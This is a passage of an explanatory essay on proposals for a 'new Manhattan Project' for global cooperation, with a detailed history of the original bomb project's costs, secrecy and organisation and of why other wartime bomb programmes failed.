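# A Manhattan Project for global cooperation: what crash programmes can and cannot do

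## What is a "Manhattan Project for global cooperation"?

The Manhattan Project was the US-led programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It grew out of a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard wrote for Albert Einstein to sign in August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an "extremely powerful bomb" might be possible. The US National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* says that Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium that October, and that the Army Corps of Engineers took on the job of building the weapon after the United States entered the war. The Corps opened the project's first headquarters in Manhattan in June 1942. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan, NY* explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, liked the dull title "Manhattan Engineer District" because the alternative,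 "Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Materials", revealed too much. The project was secret and cost about $2 billion. Groves's teams tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later.

People who want a hard problem solved fast now call for "a new Manhattan Project", and some want one for peace, disarmament or dangers that all countries share. "A Manhattan Project for global cooperation" is a label for these proposals. They differ on whether cooperation between countries is the goal or a means of making something else.

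### How the name became a stock phrase

People began using the Manhattan Project as a model for other research before the war was over. On 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, and Charles Kettering, its head of research, announced a cancer institute in New York. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *History*, they cited the bomb programme as proof of what "scientifically organized" research could do. Time reported the argument that month, saying progress against cancer could be "very rapid" if cancer research got the same money, brains and planning as the bomb. The founding gift was $4 million, a five-hundredth of what the bomb had cost.

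The set phrase came later. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) looked for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" in Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase occurs in a huge collection of scanned books. In American English, both phrases were rare throughout the Cold War, and their frequency began to rise only with the fall of the Soviet Union. The chart doesn't date the idea itself, because a search for those phrases would miss the cancer announcement of 1945 and several of the peace proposals described below.

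Wellerstein also had Google send him news stories that mentioned the project. Almost every week somebody called for a new one: for cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, thorium reactors, global warming, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements, and protecting Manhattan itself from the rising sea. In a 2008 US presidential debate, the moderator, Tom Brokaw, asked the candidates whether they would tackle energy with a Manhattan-like project or with "100,000 garages" of the Silicon Valley kind. Neither really answered, according to the magazine GOOD, but in the following months members of Congress called for a Manhattan Project for Detroit and doctors called for one for health care reform.

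In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), Wellerstein wrote that people who call for one seem to have in mind rounding up all the experts on a subject, giving them nearly unlimited resources, letting them pursue every lead, and expecting results in three to five years. He thought this a poor account of the original, which was a gamble that was unlikely to succeed. He also thought a public call for one was close to a contradiction, since the real project began with private lobbying and would have silenced anybody who campaigned for it openly. Other historians object to what the phrase leaves out. Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, told GOOD that people who draw the analogy "obviously aren't thinking much about the aftermath".

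These complaints are fair to the history, but the method may still be worth copying. Most people who call for a new Manhattan Project want a crash programme without the secrecy and the bombing. A crash programme is a state-funded effort that spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to reach a set technical goal quickly. The nuclear historian Robert Norris (2008) writes in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* that the bomb project became an "all-out crash program" when Groves was appointed on 17 September 1942. The project funded three methods of enriching uranium and one of making plutonium, in the hope that at least one would work, and it ran research, development and production in parallel. Norris thought this approach could help with technical problems such as solar and wind power, but he warned that the social, political and economic parts of climate change would be much harder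 to solve. At first sight, cooperation between countries looks like one of these harder problems.

### Two proposals for peace and shared dangers

George Cowan worked on the atomic bomb at Princeton, Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, among other places. In the 1980s he helped set up the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, with a "mini-Manhattan Project" in mind. In *Nuclear Legacy*, a speech at a 2006 symposium in Los Alamos, he treated the Manhattan Project's huge engineering effort as secondary to its distinctive feature, a small, diverse group of exceptional people drawn together by a challenge compelling enough to hold them.

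He chose the challenge of violent religious extremism, together with the poverty and instability of the societies where he thought it bred. He admitted that the original Manhattan Project was an awkward precedent, because its central aim had been to create a new and overwhelming means of coercion. A new project would have to explore "other forms of power and paths to peace", which he did not specify. He conceded that it would start without a well-defined programme, and that people who saw no options beyond economic sanctions and then military force would be slow to back it. So he asked only for a distinguished study group to discuss possible paths and draft a charter.

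The bomb project also started with a committee, but the uranium committee of 1939 had a question that physics could answer, which was whether a fission bomb would work and whether anyone could build it in time for the war. Cowan's group would have had to find such a question first.

*50 New 'Manhattan Projects'* proposes some fifty projects, each with an international team working on a single urgent problem. Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a geophysicist, and Michael Intriligator, an economist, both professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented the plan at a conference in Athens in April 2008. It built on an article that they had published with Russian, French and American colleagues in the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* in 1997. The list of candidates includes alternatives to fossil fuels, dirigibles in place of trucks, civil wars in Africa, failing states and disputes over water.

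Under the scheme, scientists would submit short outlines, and a panel of outstanding researchers would award grants to develop the best into full proposals. To protect unusual ideas from rejection by ordinary peer review, the panel would give extra weight to applicants' recent achievements and let them answer objections. The finished proposals would then be submitted to governments, international bodies or foundations for funding. Keilis-Borok and Intriligator would have considered the scheme a major success if even a few were funded.

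That makes it a competition for planning grants, far short of fifty crash programmes. The list also mixes technical problems with political ones. A team of scientists could plausibly invent a cleaner way to burn rubbish. Another suggestion, an embargo on arms shipments to sub-Saharan Africa, requires no invention, but the governments that sell the arms would have to stop, and each may suspect that a competitor will take over its customers.

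### Four things the phrase can mean

One slogan covers at least four different undertakings, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The version closest to the original is a national race, in which one country spends heavily on a technology to get ahead of its rivals or to stop depending on them. Senator Lamar Alexander's *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed a mild form of this without an enemy, with five years of work to put "America firmly on the path to clean energy independence". In artificial intelligence, the equivalent is a national AI project, in which one government leads, funds or takes over the building of the most advanced systems. It would aim for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which matches people across nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Much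 of the money would go on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A national race needs no other country's consent. Judging its prospects requires knowing why the American bomb project succeeded when others did not, what it cost, and whether AI resembles the bomb in the ways that mattered.

A crash programme for safety uses the same method to protect against a danger. In *Frist Calls For Manhattan Project For The 21st Century*, Bill Frist (2005), then majority leader of the US Senate, called for one against epidemics and bioterrorism. In 2020 Robert Siegel, a microbiologist at Stanford University, asked for a "Viral Manhattan Project" against Covid-19, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that even Wellerstein, who usually calls the comparison "a terrible analogy", was torn about that case. One country can do useful work without waiting for a treaty,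 because a vaccine that works in one place will generally work in others. The best evidence on whether such programmes can succeed is the record of other large state-led research programmes, especially those with goals harder to define than building a bomb. For AI, much depends on whether safety can serve as a technical goal, as producing an explosion did for the Manhattan Project.

In a joint build, several countries pay for and make something together. Gus O'Donnell (2015) and a group that included a former chief scientific adviser to the British government called for a "Global Apollo Program", modelled on the moon landings rather than the bomb. Countries that joined would pledge at least 0.02 per cent of their national income to a ten-year effort to make clean electricity cheaper than coal power by 2025. O'Donnell argued that the world needed "more spending, not just more coordination".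 But the spending itself requires some coordination, because a country that contributes nothing can still buy the cheaper solar panels. Central direction also has critics. Times Higher Education's *Would a ‘viral Manhattan Project’ help overcome Covid-19?* (2020) reported that when scientists proposed a global "superbody" for coronavirus research, others warned that it might close off potential solutions. What states have achieved together in big science, fighting disease and protecting the ozone layer bears most directly on joint builds, and so on any proposal for countries to develop AI under shared rules.

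In all three cases the programme produces a device, a medicine or a body of knowledge, and cooperation is at most a means of producing it. The remaining possibility is a programme that produces cooperation itself.

### Cooperation as the product

Such a programme would aim at what social scientists call a coordination problem, in which all parties would gain from acting together but each has reason not to, or cannot be sure that the others will. Military spending is an example. In Prospect's *This simple proposal for humankind could deliver a $1 trillion peace dividend* (2021), fifty Nobel laureates point out that governments feel pressure to spend more because other governments do. They could all save money by cutting together, but a government that cuts alone runs a risk. Part of the answer is verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors,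 satellites and weapons registers are used for this, and a research programme could try to improve them.

The idea is older than the stock phrase. An early version is *A Proposal for Applying the Scientific Method to Helping Solve the Problems* (1950), which Rensis Likert wrote as director of the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research. The United States and the Soviet Union were then deadlocked over international control, the plan to place dangerous atomic activities under a world body instead of national governments. Likert found it ironic that people had used the scientific method to make atomic weapons but not to find out how to control them. He proposed at least ten years of research on public opinion around the world, the training of democratic leaders, and how to run international conferences and staff international organisations.

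Likert's evidence came mostly from inside the United States. Survey researchers had found that people bought more war bonds when asked in person. The Treasury then doubled the number of potential buyers it approached, and sales of one series rose from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion between two drives in 1943. But American savers were not the Treasury's adversaries. Likert cited the view of Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that agreements with Moscow were useful only when they recorded a situation that already existed. If Acheson was right, better conferences would not have done much.

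In *What We Must Do* (1969), John Platt called for a larger effort, with whole new research centres, "perhaps comparable to Los Alamos", that would have no secrecy and would bring together scientists from many countries. Some would study peace-keeping mechanisms, and others the branch of game theory in which both sides can win or lose together. Platt reported that over half of the major social innovations since 1940 had spread or taken wide effect in less than twelve years, which he took as evidence that society can change fast enough for such research to help. The Antarctic Treaty, the partial ban on nuclear tests and the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow had each gone from proposal to practice in two to ten years. His sample is a weakness because it includes only innovations that caught on. His better argument was that researchers can work out in advance a mechanism that is too radical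 for today, and that leaders in a crisis may adopt a plan that already exists.

Daniel Ellsberg's *Manhattan Project II* (1996) took the name as well as the idea. Ellsberg, who had helped write American nuclear war plans before he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, wanted a second project to undo the legacy of the first by abolishing nuclear weapons. He hoped that 95 to 99 per cent of the world's stockpiles would be dismantled within a decade. Much of his programme was verification: an international register of all warheads and weapons-grade material, joint monitoring of warheads on their way to destruction, and inspections of the nuclear powers as strict as those that other states already had to accept. The project kept the urgency of the original, but Ellsberg acknowledged that it had to differ greatly in other ways, by being open, international, at first non-governmental, and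 "political and moral more than technical".

More than twenty years later, in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine* (2018), Ellsberg told John Mecklin that the work, which ran from 1992 to 1995, had produced "a pretty good program", but that governments had enacted almost none of it. This is evidence against the hope that a good plan is all that is missing, but weaker evidence against a crash programme as such, because Ellsberg's project never had a state behind it. Three further questions bear on cooperation as a product: what became of international control after 1945, whether research has ever brought states to an agreement they would not otherwise have reached, and whether better means of verification could do that for AI.

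A government that hears the call for a new Manhattan Project may well respond by starting a race against other countries, which can make agreement harder by giving rivals a reason to start their own projects. The original Manhattan Project was such a race, and its success created the problem that Likert, and later Ellsberg, wanted to solve.

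## What did the Manhattan Project do, and what did it cost?

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its nuclei had broken into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had escaped from the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that each split released a huge amount of energy for the size of a nucleus. Frisch named the process fission. A nucleus that splits also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission sets off two more, the number doubles at every step, and about eighty doublings will split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, which takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb.

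Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military use. After Hahn's discovery he urged other physicists to keep quiet too. Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard stopped Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had moved to New York, from publishing on the subject, but could not stop a team in Paris, which published articles in March and April 1939. By the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt that August.

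### Three slow years

Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October 1939, and the Uranium Committee met ten days later. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. The US Energy Department's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), describes how the slow pace exasperated the scientists. But doubts about a bomb were reasonable, because nobody knew how much uranium it would need.

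More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up only 0.7 per cent. Even a lump of the right material will not explode if it is too small, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit anything. The smallest amount that keeps a reaction going is called the critical mass, and in May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put it at 44 tons, more than any aircraft of the time could carry.

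In February 1940 Frisch, by then in Britain, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, redid the calculation for nearly pure uranium-235 split by fast neutrons. They got "a pound or two". The estimate was too low, but it changed the question from whether a bomb was possible to whether anyone could produce enough uranium-235. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

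An American committee had told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, that a bomb would not come before 1945. That turned out to be right, but the committee had considered only slow neutrons, and a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before much of its uranium had split. Britain's MAUD committee was right about the physics. Neither committee was a good guide to the cost. MAUD estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than forty times as much.

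The British report nearly went unused. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, filed his copy without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. But Bush had seen a draft, and he took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt sent back his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a note advising Bush to keep the papers "in your own safe".

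The army moved cautiously at first. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer to lead the work, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Groves took charge of the project on 17 September 1942, and within two days he had acquired the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. In October he gave the scientists in Chicago a week to settle on a reactor design, telling them that even wrong decisions were better than none. By Ord's count, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves's appointment and more than a hundred times that in the next three.

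### Making uranium-235 and plutonium

Most of the work went into obtaining the explosive. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element, so they behave alike in chemical reactions. Any method of separating them has to exploit the difference in their masses, which is little more than 1 per cent, and most methods have to repeat the process many times.

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was built mainly for this task. Its electromagnetic plant fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds landed in different collectors. In 1940 a single such laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, enlarged the instrument, and contractors installed hundreds of the new machines. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury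 to wind the magnets. When the first units started up in autumn 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets short-circuited. Groves shut the units down in December.

A second plant pumped uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. The lighter molecules got through slightly more often, so the gas became a little richer in uranium-235 at each barrier in a long series. For much of the war nobody could manufacture a barrier that worked. A smaller plant, added in 1944, used columns with one hot wall and one cold one, because the lighter molecules tend to drift towards the heat. The engineers eventually fed slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next, which gave them enough for one bomb by the summer of 1945.

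Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then into plutonium, which can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two. The neutrons came from a reactor, a large block of graphite and uranium in which a chain reaction runs at a steady rate. Fermi's team ran the first one under a sports stand in Chicago on 2 December 1942, at half a watt. The day before, Groves had ordered the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works.

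DuPont then had to scale up plutonium chemistry about a billionfold from the laboratory. The first Hanford reactor started on 27 September 1944, lost power after a few hours and stopped the next day because a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing the neutrons. DuPont had built room for extra fuel into the reactor, which the scientists had complained was excessively cautious, and the company could now load that fuel to overcome the xenon's effect. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945.

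Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had to turn these materials into weapons. The uranium design was fairly simple. A gun barrel fired one piece of uranium into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The laboratory planned a similar gun for plutonium, but plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons would have started the reaction early and melted the pieces before they met. In July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun. Hanford's plutonium would now be useless to the war effort unless Los Alamos could make implosion work, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly until it becomes critical.

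### Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The designers trusted the uranium gun enough to use it in combat without a full test, but they did not trust implosion, so they tested it successfully on 16 July 1945 at a desert site called Trinity. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT, and the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August with the force of about 21,000 tons. Japan surrendered on 14 August, though Wellerstein notes that historians still argue over how far the bombs caused it to do so.

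According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people immediately, 140,000 within five months and 200,000 within five years, and the death toll at Nagasaki was about 60 per cent of Hiroshima's. If that proportion holds for all three periods, the two bombs together killed about 110,000 people immediately, 220,000 by the end of 1945 and 320,000 within five years. The five-year figure is the least certain, because the longer a survivor lived, the harder it was to tell whether the bomb caused their death.

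### Where the money went

In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that the bomb would cost about $400 million. By the end of 1945 the government had spent $1.9 billion. The site accounts in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* break that sum down as follows.

| Site or item | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium-235) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
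| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants (a backup for the reactors) | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took more than 80 per cent of the project's spending, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that dominates most popular accounts, took 4 per cent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, reports that nearly three-quarters of the total went on building plants and other start-up costs rather than on operations. In his view, the government had bought a system for producing nuclear weapons, and the bombs of 1945 were its first output. Brookings divides the cost by the four bombs the project had produced by the end of August 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but any price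 per bomb is misleading because the factories kept operating after the war.

Haste also made the project more expensive. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, observes that whenever the managers had to choose between saving money and saving time, they saved time, and that later nuclear powers built their bombs for much less. Those countries also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans did not know until the Trinity test.

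The $1.9 billion spent on the Manhattan Project is equivalent to roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* gives about $30 billion in 2023 dollars, but it converts from 1946 prices. Half of the money was spent in 1944, when consumer prices were about a tenth lower, and prices have risen by nearly another tenth since 2023. The $35 billion figure corrects for both, but it understates the burden on the economy of the time, which was much smaller.

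### The share of national output

Published figures for the project's peak share of gross domestic product (GDP) differ. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Ord gives the same figure in two places, but in another says the project was using about a two-thousandth of GDP at its peak, which is 0.05 per cent.

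Norris copied the project's annual accounts from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson into a comment on a blog post by Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The table compares them with American GDP for each year, rounded to the nearest billion dollars.

| Year | Project spending | US GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | $166 billion | 0.01% |
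| 1943 | $345 million | $203 billion | 0.17% |
| 1944 | $939 million | $224 billion | 0.42% |
| 1945 | $610 million | $228 billion | 0.27% |
| 1946 | $281 million | $228 billion | 0.12% |

In the peak year, 1944, the project spent $939 million against a GDP of $224 billion, or 0.42 per cent, so the higher figure is right. (The Congressional Research Service names 1946 as the peak year, but its percentage fits only 1944.) The lower figure may come from mistakenly dividing spending in the most expensive month, $111 million in August 1944, by GDP for the whole year, which gives almost exactly a two-thousandth.

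Spending on the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945 came to about 0.85 per cent of one year's American output. With American GDP now above $30 trillion, the same share would be more than $250 billion. Yet Ord calculates that the bomb cost only as much as nine days of American military spending, and that the government spent three times as much on tanks.

### The workforce

Employment reached 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after Groves took over. This is the usual figure, but it counts only the people on the payroll at one time. At Hanford about a fifth of the construction workers left every month because they were ill, had found another job or could not stand the conditions. Wellerstein estimates from the hiring records that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or nearly one American worker in a hundred. The great majority were builders and plant operators.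 The figures for Los Alamos include a couple of thousand people at most.

Cameron Reed searched the electricity records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the power produced in the United States, according to Wellerstein. The popular figure of one-seventh by the end of the war, which Gosling gives, is probably wrong.

### How secrecy worked

Secrecy began with the scientists' own restraint. By 1940 Bush was blocking the publication of articles on uranium. Groves then divided the work into compartments, so that people knew what they needed for their own task and little else. Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Officials guarded the production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium most closely. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) explains that an outsider could use these rates to estimate how many bombs the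 United States could build.

This let Groves put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes without having to defend them in public, and the money kept coming as long as the White House backed him. A normal peacetime programme would have had to explain the leaking tanks and the missing barriers.

Congress would ordinarily have questioned the project's rising cost. But in a December 1942 letter quoted in Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Bush warned that defending the funding request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He asked instead for money that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. Bush also feared that any committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check".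 Wellerstein writes that officials had told a handful of members about the project by then, while Groves maintained that the leaders knew nothing of substance. On either account, nobody outside the project was in a position to ask why a $400 million estimate had grown almost fivefold.

Senator Harry Truman tried to investigate the project, but officials turned him away. He became vice-president in January 1945 and president on 12 April, when Roosevelt died. He received his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days later.

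### What secrecy cost

The project's purpose changed while very few people were in a position to object. It began as a deterrent in case Germany built a bomb. Wellerstein argues that as the work advanced, its leaders came to assume, mostly without discussion, that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one. By August 1944 Groves and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which would leave Japan as the target. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

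That month the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, appointed a small Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Its members discussed a harmless demonstration over lunch and rejected it, partly because the bomb might fail. They recommended an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Some of the project's scientists protested, without effect. The hidden budget may have added to the pressure to use the bomb. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, a committee member who was about to become secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Szilard was remembering an argument he had lost, so his account is weak evidence of why Truman acted, but it shows how spending without oversight can create pressure to show results.

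The same committee had about three months to plan for the world after the war. Bush had told the atomic scientists in 1941 to stay out of policy, although some of them had thought about it harder than anyone in government. As a result, Wellerstein writes, the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad. Many officials believed that there was a single atomic "secret" and that they could keep it for a long time. The industrialists who advised the Interim Committee thought the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind, and it tested a bomb four years later, in 1949.

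Soviet spies worked inside the project for much of the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there. David Greenglass, a machinist, described the explosives, and George Koval passed on information from Oak Ridge. The stolen material came to 10,000 typed pages by a Soviet estimate, and Ord reports that historians often say it sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Germany and Japan learned much less, but Wellerstein attributes that largely to their weak intelligence services in the United States, which missed several prominent leaks.

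Secrecy could even reveal information. Soviet physicists had guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names were disappearing from the scientific journals. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to define what scientists could discuss. Officials cut one sentence of the first version from the second, about the kind of poisoning that had stopped the Hanford reactor. Soviet readers compared the versions sentence by sentence, noticed the cut, and concluded that the problem must be important.

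## Why did the American bomb project succeed when others did not?

Five powers tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Ord treats their efforts as "something of a natural experiment", because all five faced the same physics and only the Americans had a bomb when the war ended. The experiment is rough because the countries differed in wealth and in how close the fighting came, and their programmes were not independent. Britain merged its work with the American project, Soviet spies copied from both, and physicists who had fled Germany worked for its enemies. Still, comparing the five countries gives some idea of which obstacles stopped the other programmes, which we could not learn from the American success alone.

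### What a country needed

Ord sets out the requirements as a tree of necessary steps and alternatives. The top level has three requirements, all necessary: the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and the development of a bomb. A country could meet the last requirement with either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb.

To build the uranium bomb, scientists had to realise that it would depend on fast neutrons. They also needed natural uranium, a way to separate out the uranium-235, and a gun to fire pieces of it together. Any separation method would do if it worked on a large scale. For the plutonium bomb, they needed the idea of plutonium, a reactor to make it in, a plant to extract it and a way to implode it. The reactor needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are much more likely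 to split uranium-235. Either graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, was enough.

The hardest part of building the uranium bomb was separating the isotopes, and the hardest part of building the plutonium bomb was implosion. Ord distinguishes steps that need "grind", meaning money and labour, from steps that need "insight", meaning sudden progress by very talented people. A rich government could pay for more grind but could not quickly get more insight, because no country could gain many more first-rate scientists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima.

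### Where the other four stopped

British scientists understood the fast-neutron bomb before the Americans did, but Britain could not spare the industry to produce the explosive in wartime. Physics Today's *Churchill's Bomb* describes how Britain quickly became a "junior partner" to the United States. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished the bomb during the war without British help.

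Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem after 1941 but was short of uranium. The Soviet Union was short of it too, with only a couple of tonnes in 1943, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. The Soviet government had cut the work back when Germany invaded in 1941 and restarted it two years later with some 20 scientists. Soviet scientists had also wrongly assumed that the uranium and the moderator had to form an even mixture, which cannot sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium. Szilard had seen in 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice would work better, because neutrons leaving one lump slow down before they reach the next, and uranium-238 then captures fewer of them. The Soviet scientists found the lattice almost as soon as spies reported, in 1943, that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium.

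Germany is the most instructive failure, because it started early. It had a secret project in 1939 and the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, and in April 1942 one of its test reactors produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Yet it never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Ord and *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) both put part of the blame on a January 1941 measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe, who concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be a moderator. The Germans turned instead to heavy water, and relied on a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

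*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the wartime reports and simulates Bothe's experiment. It finds that he overestimated the absorption by about a fifth, but that American physicists made the same error because both sides used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. The real difference was the purity of the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, and the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the graphite in Fermi's Chicago reactor. The Americans had come across an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. This account, in which the Germans were right to reject the graphite they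 had, is more convincing than the story of a blunder because the simulation closely reproduces Bothe's raw data.

Poor organisation made Germany's problems worse. Reed describes two rival programmes at the start of the war, one under the education ministry and one under the army, and the army took over the ministry's uranium. In December 1941, with its troops stalled outside Moscow, the army told the scientists that it could justify the work only if they were certain of an application in the foreseeable future. It then handed control back to the civilians. On 6 June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the munitions minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some buildings, whereas Roosevelt had told Bush three months earlier that time was "very much of the essence".

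Money could not have solved two of the German bomb project's problems. Pure coke was not for sale, and half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists cited before 1933 had emigrated. These problems would have remained even if Germany could have paid for a bomb. Ord thinks it could have, because it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project.

### Paying for every route

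In spring 1942 James Conant, who worked closely with Bush, told him that five production methods looked equally promising, and that dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". That October, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was, and they thought it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anything between ten and a thousand guests.

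*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) shows how close the project came to failing. At first its leaders treated the methods as competitors and expected to pick one. By mid-1944 they had a workable gun-type bomb design but too little uranium-235 for it, and they would soon have plenty of plutonium without a workable bomb design that could use it.

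The project succeeded in enriching uranium by combining competing methods. It had passed over thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one, because the method could not enrich uranium far enough for a weapon. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it for the first stage only. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant, and by April 1945 the engineers had settled on the best order: thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle explains that this was possible because all three processes made the same product, uranium at different levels of enrichment, and nothing else had to pass between them. Many rival technologies cannot be combined this way.

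Los Alamos could still use its plutonium because it had a backup design. Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on implosion in case the plutonium gun failed. When it did, he reorganised the laboratory around implosion in only two weeks.

The uranium and plutonium bombs posed very different problems, yet both were ready in the summer of 1945. Ord says they were ready within three days of each other, and he credits accurate timetabling as well as coincidence, since the managers could put more money into whichever bomb was falling behind. Three days is the gap between the two attacks, though, and Groves's teams had already exploded a plutonium device at Trinity three weeks before Hiroshima. In hindsight either route would have been enough, and the plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium one, but nobody could have known that in 1942.

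Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later used the project as their model for parallel research. According to Lenfle, they concluded that the method suits problems where nobody knows enough to choose an approach with confidence and there is no time to try them one by one, but that the benefit of each extra attempt falls quickly after the third or fourth. Building before the research is finished can also be wasteful. Norris recounts that Groves ordered the removal of newly installed machines for making diffusion barriers from a factory because he had come to prefer another design. During the Cold War, congressional committees blamed the same practice for wasting billions of dollars on defective planes, missiles and tanks.

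### The centrifuge

The project also gave up on the gas centrifuge, which later became the best separation method. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube in which the heavier uranium-238 gathers at the wall and the lighter uranium-235 near the middle. Many scientists thought at first that it was the best hope, and in 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012).

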